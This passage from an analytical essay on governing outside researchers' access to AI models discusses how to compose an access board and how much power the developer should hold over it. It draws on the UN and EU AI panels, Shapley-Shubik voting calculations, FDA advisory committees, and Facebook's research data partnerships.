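The point about uncrystallized interests applies best to an access board, because hardly anyone has a settled opinion on who should see a model's token probabilities, and new models bring harms that nobody has campaigned about. Distrust matters too, particularly among people harmed by automated decisions. The conditions about fitness to rule and legitimacy apply better to a parliament than to a technical board that most people would never hear of. *Contingent Yes Revisited* (Mansbridge, 2023) repeats that the effort people put into descriptive representation should vary with the need for it.

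Mansbridge argues that left-handers should have a voice when a decision depends on something they know about, such as the design of surgical instruments, or when their interests conflict with other people's. She was answering critics who asked why, if groups deserve seats, left-handers and redheads shouldn't have them too. Her test is useful for the access board. Input from native speakers of small languages, for example, matters much more for a study of multilingual safeguards than for a study of whether a model has memorized software licenses.

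The number of members each group needs is less clear. Mansbridge gives several reasons why a group usually needs more than one, though in theory one person should be enough to bring its perspective into the discussion. People with a minority view may keep quiet until others who share it are present, and the other members may doubt that a lone member's view is widely shared. People within a group also disagree, and one person can't show the range of their opinions. Finally, much of the work happens in committees, so a group needs enough members to spread among them. This last reason applies especially strongly to the board proposed in 2022, which would do most of its reviewing in panels of about three.

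### How far 12 seats go

Suppose somebody picks board members at random from a population in which a group has share *p*. Each member has a probability of 1 − *p* of coming from outside the group. The chance that all *n* members do is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one belongs to the group is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If members were drawn at random, a group with 10% of the population would have a 72% chance of at least one seat on a board of 12 and a 27% chance on a panel of three. The board would need 29 members to raise that chance to 95%. The table also shows the chances for bodies of 40 and 60, the sizes of the AI panels that the United Nations and the European Union first appointed in 2026.

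| Group's share | 3 members | 12 members | 40 members | 60 members | Members needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 5 |
| 20% | 49% | 93% | over 99% | over 99% | 14 |
| 10% | 27% | 72% | 99% | over 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 14% | 46% | 87% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 3% | 11% | 33% | 45% | 299 |

These figures give the chance that a group has at least one member on the board. If Mansbridge is right that people need others from their group present before they speak up, the chance of having at least two matters more. For the 10% group on a board of 12, that chance is only 34%.

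Real appointments aren't random, and whoever makes them can reserve a board seat for the group. But that member may not sit on every review panel. Suppose the board has exactly one member from the group, who isn't the developer's reviewer. If the chairs draw the other two reviewers for each panel at random from the remaining 11 members, this person will sit on 2/11, or 18%, of the panels. The chairs could instead assign the member to every request that concerns the group, but this could mean a lot of work for one person, and it would be a pity if the board's only African member reviewed only studies about Africa.

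A board is even less able to include every combination of traits. Two sexes, five world regions and three sectors (say, academia, industry and civil society) make 30 combinations, or 60 if each is also divided by disability. Twelve people can cover every sex, region and sector, because one member can be a woman, an African and an academic, but they can't cover every combination, and the gaps may follow a pattern. Mansbridge points out that if nearly all the women in a legislature are white and nearly all its Black members are men, people may conclude that Black women don't belong there. Separate counts of women and Black members wouldn't show how few Black women there were.

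### The UN and EU scientific panels

Neither the UN panel nor the EU panel reviews researchers' requests, but both had to turn "broad representation" into rules for actual seats.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a 40-member panel to assess AI research once a year. Membership should be balanced by region and sex, and no more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they don't officially speak for their governments.

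The United Nations' *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The selectors first judged expertise and then considered balance. They selected 19 women and 21 men from all five of the UN's regional groups. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The UN panel covers the world's regions but doesn't mirror its population. If seats were proportional to population, India and China would have about seven each, but the rules allow each country at most two. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two Americans and one person from Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people. This distribution suits a panel meant to hear from many kinds of places better than one whose members vote on how to divide something among the world's people.

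Demographic balance did not settle whether the panel was legitimate. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Inquirer reported that the Trump administration objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had selected the members, and to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The UN's secretary-general replied that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates. An even split between men and women doesn't answer either objection. A wider spread of countries could worsen the concern about authoritarian influence, since it brings in citizens of states that Washington distrusts. An access board could at least answer the objection about transparency by publishing how it chose its members from the applicants.

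The EU's scientific panel advises on enforcing the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Selection criteria and composition of the scientific panel* (2025) allows up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI providers. At least four-fifths must come from EU countries or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, which belong to the European Economic Area. Each of these countries should have between one and three members, though the minimum applies only if the country has qualified applicants and the panel can still cover the expertise it needs.

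The membership list published by the European Commission has 47 people from the EU, covering all 27 countries, and one each from Norway and Iceland. That makes 49, one more than the minimum. No member is from Liechtenstein. The other 11 members include two Americans, two Britons and two Canadians, but only one African and one Asian national, and no one from Latin America. Germany has three members and Malta has one, although Germany has about 150 times as many people.

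This choice of whom to represent is clear, and reasonable for a body that helps enforce European law, but it would suit an access board badly because a developer's models and the researchers who want to study them aren't confined to one region. The EU's rule on sex is also rather weak. The Commission prefers the underrepresented sex only when two candidates are equally qualified, and selectors can usually find a difference in qualifications if they look for one.

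The EU panel has members of 37 nationalities, but the Commission says that most of them work in academia. Bengio belongs to both panels. A board can therefore include many nationalities and still draw on a fairly small professional circle, and an access board chosen the same way would reproduce the researchers' point of view.

### Quotas, rotation, lot and consultation

Quotas are the surest way to get particular groups onto a board. Mansbridge dislikes permanent quotas because they can't adjust as needs change and because they imply that any woman can represent all women. A cap avoids some of these problems. If the access board copied the UN's limit of two members per nationality, its 12 members would have at least six nationalities, but no country would have a reserved seat.

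Quotas and caps are awkward when stakeholder groups name their own members. Suppose developers, academics and civil society fill eight seats with six men and two women. A neutral body filling the other four seats would then have to choose only women to reach an even split. It would be easier to ask each group for twice as many names as it has seats and let the neutral body choose among them.

Rotation lets groups that are left out this year join the board later. If four of the 12 members leave each year, the board would need almost five years to cover all 30 combinations of sex, region and sector, even if no newcomer repeated one. That is a long time in AI, and a group that joins in year five has had no say in the first four years of decisions. Rotation is more useful for preventing one person from representing a group permanently.

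Selection by lot fills seats at random from the public, rather than from the researchers who apply for access, so no one, including the developer, can pick a friendly member. Mansbridge, who had studied New England town meetings, thought a random sample of citizens would make a plausible assembly, though not an ideal one. She thought a national legislature chosen this way would lose too much skill, and she preferred to keep such bodies advisory for a good while.

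The access board is already advisory, but most of its work is technical, so a lottery seems best suited to the lay seats. The organizers could write to a large random sample of people, ask who is willing to serve, group the volunteers by sex, region and age, and draw members at random from each group. Grouping helps because small draws are often lopsided. If all 12 seats went to random members of the public, one sex would get three or fewer of them about 15% of the time. Members would also need to be paid, or the volunteers would mostly be people with free time.

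A board can consult far more groups than it can seat. The UN panel may consult outside experts informally. The EU has a separate advisory forum for industry, civil society and academia, and keeps a reserve list of qualified people it didn't appoint to its scientific panel. An access board could keep a similar list by language, country and experience, and consult an Amharic speaker when reviewing a study that involves Amharic.

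Because advisers are easy to ignore, the board should have to respond to their main points in writing before it makes a recommendation. With that requirement, consultation seems the best way to hear from the people a particular study concerns. Caps on the number of permanent members from any one group would keep the permanent membership reasonably varied, and a lottery could fill the lay seats.

### Token seats

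A board may give an underrepresented group a seat mainly to appear inclusive. This worry has some basis in AI. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that Access Now, a digital rights organization, left the Partnership on AI in 2020. The partnership brought companies and civil society together, and Access Now complained that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in it.

In their survey, 19 of the 46 auditors who answered the question (41%) called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two (4%) linked to a description of their methods with evidence that they had done so. Some of the others may have involved these people under confidentiality agreements, so the true share could be higher. The survey is from 2022 and is weak evidence about evaluators in 2026.

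One interviewee, who led internal audits at a social media company, had seen "lots of feel-good moments" in meetings with affected people. A few product tweaks followed, but no changes to models, code or data. This is one person's experience, but it illustrates the risk of including affected people and listening to them politely with little changing as a result.

If a group's seats on the board are token, that is a reason to give its members more power, since excluding the group would hardly help it. The board could seat at least two people from any group it thinks important, pay them, let them bring a request to the full board when they disagree with a panel, and publish their dissents. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes accountability by punishment from accountability by explanation, and explanation is more realistic for unelected members. A member representing workers or users could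 explain each year how they had handled the requests that mattered to those people.

None of this fully solves the problem of one person speaking for many. Mansbridge gives the example of two Black members of Congress, William Gray and George Crockett. Gray didn't support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget because he chaired the House Budget Committee. Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing to let the Palestinian leader Yasir Arafat into the country. She argues that the two together represented Black Americans better than either would have alone. A 12-seat board will rarely have room for that much variety within each group, so it should treat what members say about their groups as evidence of the groups' views, not as a definitive account of them.

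### Traits and expertise

The other common objection is that filling seats by demographic trait leaves fewer seats to fill by skill. Mansbridge (2015) concedes in *Should Workers Represent Workers?* that emphasizing people's backgrounds can distract from their ability and their desire to promote good policies.

In her 1999 paper, she proposes asking why the group has so few members. If the reason is unrelated to ability to do the job, and the trait is common, then adding it to the selection criteria should barely lower the talent of those selected. The UN's experience is consistent with this. It had about 65 applicants per seat, so even if only one in ten was good enough, the selectors had six or seven qualified people for each seat and could balance regions and sexes among them.

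Seats that require a narrow combination of qualifications would be harder to fill. Few people can judge whether a fine-tuning study is sound, speak Amharic, have no ties to a developer, and have several weeks a year to spare. A board that insists on finding all of this in one person may well end up with a weak reviewer or an empty seat. It could instead pair a technical member with an outside adviser who speaks the language.

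The objection also takes a narrow view of expertise. A reviewer has to judge whether a study is important, and someone who has lived with a problem may know more about that than a machine learning professor. But having a particular trait doesn't guarantee this kind of knowledge. A professor in London who was born in Lagos may know less about how poor Nigerians use a chatbot than a Lagos shop owner of any background. Mansbridge counts shared experience as part of descriptive representation, so a farmer can represent farmers. The access board would often learn more by asking candidates what they have seen and done than by asking which categories they belong to.

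## The developer's seat, vote and final decision

The 2022 proposal lets the developer overrule all the other members, however carefully they are chosen. Liang and colleagues gave only brief reasons for limiting developers' role without excluding them, and stronger arguments exist on both sides.

### What developers would bring

A developer controls the servers that hold its model's weights, so a board's approval gives researchers access only if the developer cooperates. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a third party, such as the US National AI Research Resource, could manage an interface for researchers. The developer would still have to connect its models to that interface, either voluntarily or because the law required it.

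Reviewers also need facts that only the developer's staff have. In the invented privacy study, only the developer knew whether it already had a searchable index of its training data. Staff may also know that the company will soon retire the model, or that the logs a researcher wants contain customers' conversations. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that researchers may not know which permissions to request for the newest models. One of the developer's engineers could suggest a form of access that the applicant had never heard of.

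Security and liability are reasons to give the developer some control as well as a chance to speak. An engineer may not be able to tell a dozen outsiders how an attacker could get from a researcher's account to the weights, because the explanation would help an attacker. After a leak, customers and courts would probably blame the company before the people who had recommended the study. A board that could order access without bearing the consequences might approve it too readily. The developer may also have promised customers to keep their data private, and a board can't release the developer from that promise.

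These arguments justify refusing a study because it is unsafe or unlawful, but not because the developer finds the question unimportant or expects an embarrassing answer.

### Why developers are poor judges of their critics

A developer that votes on a request to study its own model is judging potential critics. Its reviewer may work with the people whose safeguards the study would test, and even an honest reviewer will find it easier to spot flaws in a study that could embarrass a colleague. Anderljung and colleagues recall that tobacco companies hid data showing their products were harmful and made fraudulent safety claims for about fifty years. They expect AI developers to have similar incentives when describing the risks of their products. The comparison doesn't show that AI developers have behaved as badly.

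Seger and colleagues note that favoritism may arise out of necessity when a company gets more access requests than it can handle.

The other reviewers would depend on the developer for many of their facts. If the engineer says that a test would take six months, or that token probabilities would expose the model's design, a professor and a lawyer can't easily check. Such a claim could settle a request before anyone voted. Removing the developer from the board wouldn't solve this, because the board would still have to ask the company. A member who had recently worked at a leading developer but no longer had ties to one would help more.

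The developer's presence could also make the board look more independent than it is. Anderljung and colleagues warn that badly designed outside scrutiny can create "a false sense of security", citing Enron's auditors, who were not independent of the company's management. When a company picks its testers alone, everyone can see who chose them. If professors and civil society groups advise it, the company can say that a review board considers every request, even though it still decides which critics get in. Readers might well assume such a board is independent, since later papers on research access described the 2022 board that way.

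### The two cases and legitimacy

If a board is judged by who takes part, developers have a good claim to be heard, because access decisions affect their costs, security and products. A board could meet this standard without giving the developer a seat or a vote, if it heard from the developer before each recommendation.

The developer's vote is hardest to justify on grounds of fair procedure, which requires that reviewers with a stake in the outcome don't decide it. Suppose two neutral reviewers and the developer vote on each request. The developer has a reason to support applicants whose studies would flatter it and oppose its critics, so critics have a harder time getting approved. Giving every developer the same vote on its own models treats developers equally, but it doesn't remove this disadvantage for critics.

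Nobody has compared access boards with and without developers, so it is hard to say which would produce better results. The developer would probably make the board better informed about a study's feasibility and danger, but more biased about its importance. The board would lose little by leaving the developer out when a linguist wants to prompt a public model, because judging that request takes little inside knowledge. Inside knowledge matters a great deal when somebody wants the weights of an unreleased model, but the developer also has much more at stake in that decision.

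Overall, these standards favor letting the developer speak freely about a study of its own model without voting on it. They also do not rule out a refusal on security or legal grounds after the review.

### Five possible roles

A developer could be a witness, a non-voting member, an ordinary voting member, a member with a veto, or the final decision-maker. These roles run from least to most formal power.

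As a witness, the developer would answer the board's questions and then leave. The board would get most of the technical facts, and members could discuss them without an employee of the developer listening. But nobody from the company would be there to correct a misunderstanding later, and the board might not know what to ask.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, gives companies a role like this. It often consults committees of outside experts, where companies can present their data and members of the public can speak. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, cites three studies that found drug companies had funded some of these public speakers or their organizations, often for travel. An AI developer could likewise encourage friendly researchers to testify, so an access board should ask witnesses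 who funds them.

A non-voting member still takes part in the discussion. Many FDA committees have one from industry. Under the regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, this member can vote only on procedural matters, such as approving the minutes, and represents the industry as a whole rather than one company. If a case affects the member's own employer, the member must disclose this but can stay and speak in general terms, without discussing the company's position. The regulation also prohibits "unseemly advocacy". Another part, reproduced by LegalFix, exempts these members from the usual rule on financial conflicts because they represent an interest and have no vote.

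The FDA therefore splits between two people the roles that the 2022 proposal gives to one. The company defends its own drug, while the industry member explains how companies in general see the issue. An access board could do the same by calling the developer's engineer as a witness and including one industry member in its discussions. But there are only a few leading AI developers, so the industry member would often work for a direct competitor. The FDA lets industry members see trade secrets only if it has appointed them as special government employees. A similar restriction would protect the developer under review, but could keep the industry member out of the discussions where technical knowledge is most useful.

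Even a seat without a vote can cause distrust. In April 2025 the FDA said it would stop employees of the companies it regulates from serving on its advisory committees where the law allowed, with rare exceptions. Its commissioner called their membership a "cozy relationship". The employees could still attend meetings and present their views. pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees* expected little change, because a 1997 law required an industry member on each committee and these members already had no vote. But according to Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committees*, the law required industry members only on new committees, and the FDA had chosen to add them to older ones. The policy could therefore affect more committees than pharmaphorum thought.

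People who have served on US FDA advisory committees seem fairly comfortable with letting someone take part without a vote. HBW Insight's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea* reports a survey of more than 400 respondents, in which 67% would let experts with conflicts of interest take part without a vote, 23% would let them vote, and 10% would exclude them. These experts aren't company representatives, so support for a non-voting seat for the developer might be lower.

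A developer with an ordinary vote would have the same say as a professor or a lay member. Some public committees give industry several seats. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) set up an FDA committee on radiation from electronic products with 15 members, five of them from the affected industries. That committee deals with safety standards for whole classes of products, so a single company usually has less at stake than a developer whose own model is under study.

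The developer could have a veto with published reasons, so that the board's approval would take effect unless the developer blocked it and publicly explained why. The board would need a deadline for vetoes and a list of acceptable reasons, or the developer could cite "security" to refuse almost anything. The developer should say what could go wrong and why a more limited form of access wouldn't prevent it. If a full explanation would help attackers, the developer could give the details to the board's security expert, who would tell the public only whether they supported the refusal.

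A developer with the final decision, as in the 2022 proposal, can refuse a study that the board supported or approve one that the board opposed.

### Measuring voting power

The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, measures how much formal power a voting rule gives each member. Suppose the members join the "yes" side one at a time. At some point, a new member turns a losing group into a winning one, and that member is pivotal. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal:

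index of member *i* = (number of orders in which *i* is pivotal) / *n*!

Here *n* is the number of voters, and *n*!, or *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1, is the number of orders in which they can join. The members' indices always add up to 1.

The members of a seven-person board can join in support of a proposal in 5,040 possible orders. If approval takes four ordinary votes, the fourth member to join is pivotal because that vote secures approval. Each member is fourth in one-seventh of the orders, so a developer with one seat has one-seventh of the voting power.

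Now suppose that approval takes four votes and one of them must be the developer's. If the developer joins first, second or third, the fourth person to join is pivotal. If the developer joins fourth or later, the group wins only when the developer joins. The developer is therefore pivotal in four of the seven positions and has 4/7 of the power. The other six members share the remaining 3/7, so each has 1/14.

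With the final decision, the developer's "yes" is enough alone and nobody else's is. The developer has all of the power.

| Developer's role | Developer's index | Index of each other voter |
|---|---|---|
| Witness or non-voting member, with seven others voting | 0 | 1/7 |
| One of seven ordinary votes | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| Veto on a board of seven | 4/7 | 1/14 |
| Final decision | 1 | 0 |

A developer can block a study it opposes whether it has a veto or the final decision, so the difference matters less to a critic than the table suggests. Under a veto, the other members can use their 3/7 only to stop studies that the developer wants to allow. That could keep the developer from favoring its friends, but only if it had promised not to give them access outside the board.

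The board could weaken the veto by letting a large majority override it. If five of the other six members could do so, the developer would be pivotal only when it joined fourth or fifth, and its index would fall to 2/7. If an override required all six, the index would be 3/7. Either rule would need to be enforceable by contract or law, because the developer could otherwise ignore the override and leave the researcher without an account.

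Developers that always vote together have more power than their number of seats suggests. Suppose three of a board's seven members are developers who vote as a bloc, and a decision needs four votes. If the bloc and the other four members join a coalition in random order, the bloc is equally likely to have zero, one, two, three or four members ahead of it. With none ahead, its three votes are not enough, and with all four ahead, the coalition has already won. The bloc is pivotal in the other three cases, so the developers have 3/5 of the power with 3/7 of the seats.

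In general, if *b* of *n* members vote together, hold no more than half the seats, and need a simple majority for approval, their combined index is

*b* / (*n* − *b* + 1).

| Developers voting together | Share of seats | Share of power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 43% | 60% |
| 3 of 12 | 25% | 30% |
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 44% |
| 6 of 12 | 50% | 86% |

On the 12-member boards, approval takes seven votes. If the developers vote together, four of them have 4/9 of the voting power and six have 6/7, although half the seats may sound balanced. These figures are too high if rivals sometimes vote against each other, as they might when one wants another's model to fail a test.

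### A place on every panel

Under the 2022 proposal, small panels would review requests instead of the full board. If the board had 12 members and the chairs formed each three-person panel from the developer's reviewer and two other members chosen at random, the developer would sit on every panel for its own models, while each other member would sit on about 18% of them.

If panels of three decided by majority vote, the developer would have 1/3 of the formal power over each request for its models, and each other board member would have an average of 2/11 × 1/3, or about 6%. In a vote of the full board, the developer would have 1/12, so moving the vote to panels would quadruple its share. The 2022 proposal has no such vote, but the calculation matters for anyone who wants to give the panels binding power.

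The developer would also gain experience that the others lacked. After 100 requests, it would have taken part in every discussion of its models and learned which objections the chairs accept, while a civil society member would have seen about 18 of the requests. If the developer said that a certain form of access was impossible, nobody on the panel might remember that it had given someone else that access. A record of past cases that all members could search would help.

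The chairs could also assign three voting reviewers and have the developer attend without a vote. Each of the other members would then sit on 3/11, or 27%, of the panels. That is 50% more work for them, but it seems worthwhile for requests where the developer has a lot to lose.

### What the index leaves out

The Shapley-Shubik index is based only on the voting rule. It treats every order in which members could join a coalition as equally likely, and leaves out persuasion, publicity, and control over which questions reach the board.

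The FDA shows how much formal power and influence might differ. It makes the final decision on every drug, so its advisory committees would have an index of zero. Yet in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found that the FDA's actions agreed with 262 of 298 committee votes (88%) held from 2010 to 2021. Among new drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favorable vote and 700 days after an unfavorable one.

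This may overstate the committees' influence. As Daval and colleagues say, committees may persuade the FDA, but their members may also just predict its decision. The FDA could also set up a committee in a way that favors the decision it wants. We can't tell how much of the 88% agreement each explanation accounts for.

An AI developer would probably follow its advisers less often than the FDA does, at least on studies that could embarrass it. The FDA doesn't sell the drugs it judges, and the law requires it to hold committee meetings in public, with rare exceptions. It still approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers voted almost unanimously against it, but the approval drew heavy scrutiny. Far fewer people would notice if an AI company refused a researcher access to token probabilities.

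A body with the final decision can also ask for advice less often. The FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite another study in which the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills complains that FDA leaders have handpicked separate "expert panels" that bypass the regular committees. Under the 2022 proposal, an AI developer could avoid unwelcome advice by posting fewer calls or leaving its most controversial model out of them. To prevent this, the board could require participating developers to accept requests for any model they sell or use internally.

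The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* describes a survey of 30 FDA committee members in which 87% gave voting the highest score for importance. The survey is small, and people may overrate a power they hold. But a vote produces a clear public record, which makes it easier to see when the final decision-maker has ignored the advice.

### Financial ties and votes at the FDA

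A developer could also gain influence through the other members, by paying them or funding their work. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, tested whether members with financial ties to drug companies voted in those companies' favor. The data covered 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Pham-Kanter used a statistical model to estimate how the odds of a vote for the sponsor, the company whose product was under review, differed between members with and without ties. The odds are the chance of a vote for the sponsor divided by the chance of a vote against it.

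Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it compared with members without ties (*p* = 0.03). If members without ties voted for a drug half the time, members with ties only to its sponsor would do so about 60% of the time. AJMC reports that Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, later gave a similar estimate of 10 percentage points. The odds ratio was 4.97 for members who served on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, which means they would vote for the drug about 83% of the time under the same assumption.

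Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors were not significantly more likely to vote for the sponsor than members without ties (odds ratio 1.16, *p* = 0.48). *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) reports that members who received honoraria from both sides were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members without ties.

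The evidence that several ties cancel out is weaker than it looks. The ratios of 1.49 and 1.16 each come from a comparison with members who had no ties, and the fact that only one is statistically significant doesn't show that the two groups with ties differ from each other. The groups may also differ in other ways. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that members with many ties might have more expertise or be more skeptical. The study also doesn't establish that a tie caused anyone's vote, since a company may hire experts who already like its drug. It can't identify the correct vote either, and some of the members who favored the sponsor may have been right.

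Other studies found little or no effect. Pink Sheet describes a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen of 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. It found that some kinds of conflict were only weakly related to voting, and that excluding the conflicted members wouldn't have changed the outcomes. Gaffney (2015) reports a later paper with a similar conclusion in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*.

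These results can be consistent with Pham-Kanter's, because a small bias in a few members rarely changes a large committee's decision. At the median meeting in the 2014 study, about 13% of those present had a conflict, or between one and two people on a committee of 11. If each became 10 percentage points more likely to vote for the drug, the expected count in favor would rise by about one-seventh of a vote.

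A bias of the same size would matter more on an access panel of three, where one reviewer decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree. If the other two disagreed half the time, a reviewer who was 10 percentage points more likely to side with the developer would change about 5% of the results.

We can't tell from the study how a developer's own employee would vote, though a full-time job probably has at least as much influence as a consulting contract. The study is more useful for judging the other members. A professor who is a paid adviser only to OpenAI should not review requests to study OpenAI's models. A professor with small grants from several developers is probably less of a concern, but the board shouldn't judge members only by how many ties they have because, as Pham-Kanter warned, biased experts could take money from more companies to look balanced.

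The board would have to check members' ties to organizations the developer funds, as well as payments to the members themselves. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At about 11%, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review. Often nobody disclosed these connections at the meeting. The study didn't test whether the connections affected votes, but they could give a company an ally in a seat meant for the public. On a board of seven, a developer and one completely reliable ally would together have 1/3 of the formal power with only 2/7 of the seats.

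An access board should publish its conflict rules before it hears its first request. The FDA withdrew its guidance on how it judged members' financial conflicts in 2019, and GAO found in March 2026 that the agency still hadn't published a replacement. GAO counted 15 recusals among 496 invitations to meetings about opioids and related drugs, but outsiders can't tell whether that was too few without knowing the criteria.

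### Who sets the degree of access

Seger and colleagues suggest a "multistakeholder governance body" that would handle researchers' requests and could set how much access each researcher gets. They want to prevent "independence by permissions", in which academics do good independent work but the developer's permissions determine what they can study. The privacy researcher in the invented case faced this problem when she had to drop the lookups.

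A developer could accept every recommendation to approve a study and still protect itself by offering access too limited to answer the study's question. The power to set the degree of access may therefore matter more than a yes-or-no vote on the request. The body that Seger and colleagues describe could set the degree of access instead of the developer.

Their proposal is very short, however, and they call it only "one possible solution". They don't say whether developers would have seats, how members would vote, or how the body would enforce its decisions. They suggest that in Britain the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, might take on the role. A government body could get legal power over developers more easily than a university-hosted board could, but officials have their own reasons to avoid embarrassing research.

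To set the degree of access, a board must know what is technically possible. Seger and colleagues doubt that developers have clear incentives to reveal everything they know or suspect about their models. One remedy would be to require each developer to list the forms of access its staff and outside evaluators already use for a model, with the rough cost of each. The board could then start from that list rather than from the engineer's opinion.

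The developer could have a seat without a vote and a limited right of refusal. It would explain the technical facts and stay for the discussion. The board would choose the degree of access, and the developer would have perhaps 30 days to refuse on published security, legal or cost grounds, or to offer another form of access that would still let the researchers answer their question. Companies may not accept even this unless a law requires it, since OpenAI has kept control over what its own chosen assessors can see.

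## What happened when companies shared control of research data

Facebook and several drug companies have already let outsiders help decide who may study their data. Like AI developers, these companies held something researchers could not get elsewhere and had reason to worry about what the researchers would find.

### Social Science One

Facebook agreed to the Social Science One project in April 2018, just after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic had sold data on Facebook users to a political consultancy. Two political scientists, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, designed and chaired it. King and Persily (2019) describe the problem in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*: companies would give full inside information to consultants, who weren't free to publish, but not to outside academics, who were.

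One proposal for sharing Facebook's data gave inside access and the freedom to publish to separate groups of academics. A commission of senior academics would sign nondisclosure agreements, see whatever they needed inside Facebook, and give up the right to publish from it. They would use what they learned to write calls for proposals, and other academics would then apply for particular datasets and publish their results without needing Facebook's approval.

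After peer review, the commission made the final choice of researchers, because only its members knew which topics touched on lawsuits or trade secrets. Facebook had no say in choosing reviewers or winners. If Facebook withheld information it had promised, the commission had a duty to tell the public and didn't need permission. On paper, this gave outsiders far more power than the AI review board proposed in 2022 would have had. It also combined trusted people with inside access and an open call for outside researchers, which AI companies kept separate in 2026.

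Facebook still kept a good deal of control. Facebook and the charitable foundations that funded the research appointed the co-chairs, who chose the other members (more than 80 academics served). Facebook chose the general topic, social media's effect on democracy and elections. It could step in if a project threatened users' privacy, a lawsuit, proprietary information or the company's "competitive standing", and a company could interpret that last ground very broadly. The eight foundations, which ranged from the Charles Koch Foundation to the Omidyar Network, pooled their money so that none of them could steer a study.

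The design worked for choosing researchers but not for getting them data. In April 2019 more than 60 researchers at 30 institutions won the first grants. That August, King and Persily were still working to make the datasets available, and the funders said they would wind the program down unless Facebook delivered the data by the end of September. Facebook missed the deadline, citing the difficulty of protecting users' privacy. In December the co-chairs and their European advisers complained publicly. The main dataset, which covered web links shared on Facebook, came out in February 2020, 22 months after the launch. Facebook had added random noise to the data to protect users.

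The funders' threat was aimed at the wrong party, since it would have cost the researchers their grants but cost Facebook no money. The public complaint may have done more, because the data arrived two months later. But Facebook had already been preparing the dataset, so it's hard to know whether the complaint made a difference.

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the dataset had left out about half of its American users, the ones whose political leanings it couldn't classify. Researchers had been working with the data for a year and a half. An Italian academic had noticed that the numbers didn't match a report Facebook had published. King and Persily had meant the commission to vouch for the data, but it hadn't caught the error. Nothing suggests that Facebook left the users out on purpose. An AI access board would have the same weakness if it approved requests but couldn't test whether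 the developer had supplied what it promised.

Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, thought the two-part design was reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals, but perhaps not for every kind of data. The same seems true for AI, since few people would sign away their right to publish to oversee ordinary prompting of a public model.

### The Meta 2020 election studies

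Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, tried a closer collaboration for the 2020 US election. King and Persily recommended two academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who put together an outside team of 17, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. There was no open call for applications.

The academics and Meta's researchers ran experiments on consenting users. For example, some people switched off their accounts for a few weeks, and others saw posts in chronological order instead of the order Meta's algorithm chose. The academics made the final decisions on research design, how to interpret the analyses and how to frame the papers. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. Meta's staff kept the raw data on individual users. The academics could check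 the code and watch over a shared screen while a Meta researcher ran it.

The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who sat in on 350 online meetings and interviewed 41 people. He published his assessment in *Science* in 2023 and explained it to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he didn't think other companies and academics should copy the arrangement, which had produced "independence by permission".

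Part of his reasoning concerned which questions the academics could study. Meta could reasonably refuse anything that endangered users' privacy or broke a legal obligation, but it also turned down ideas for testing new features that might have reduced polarization. The academics could test Facebook as it was or with parts removed, but not with new features added.

The academics also didn't always know what data to ask for. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another team on the project had. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything.

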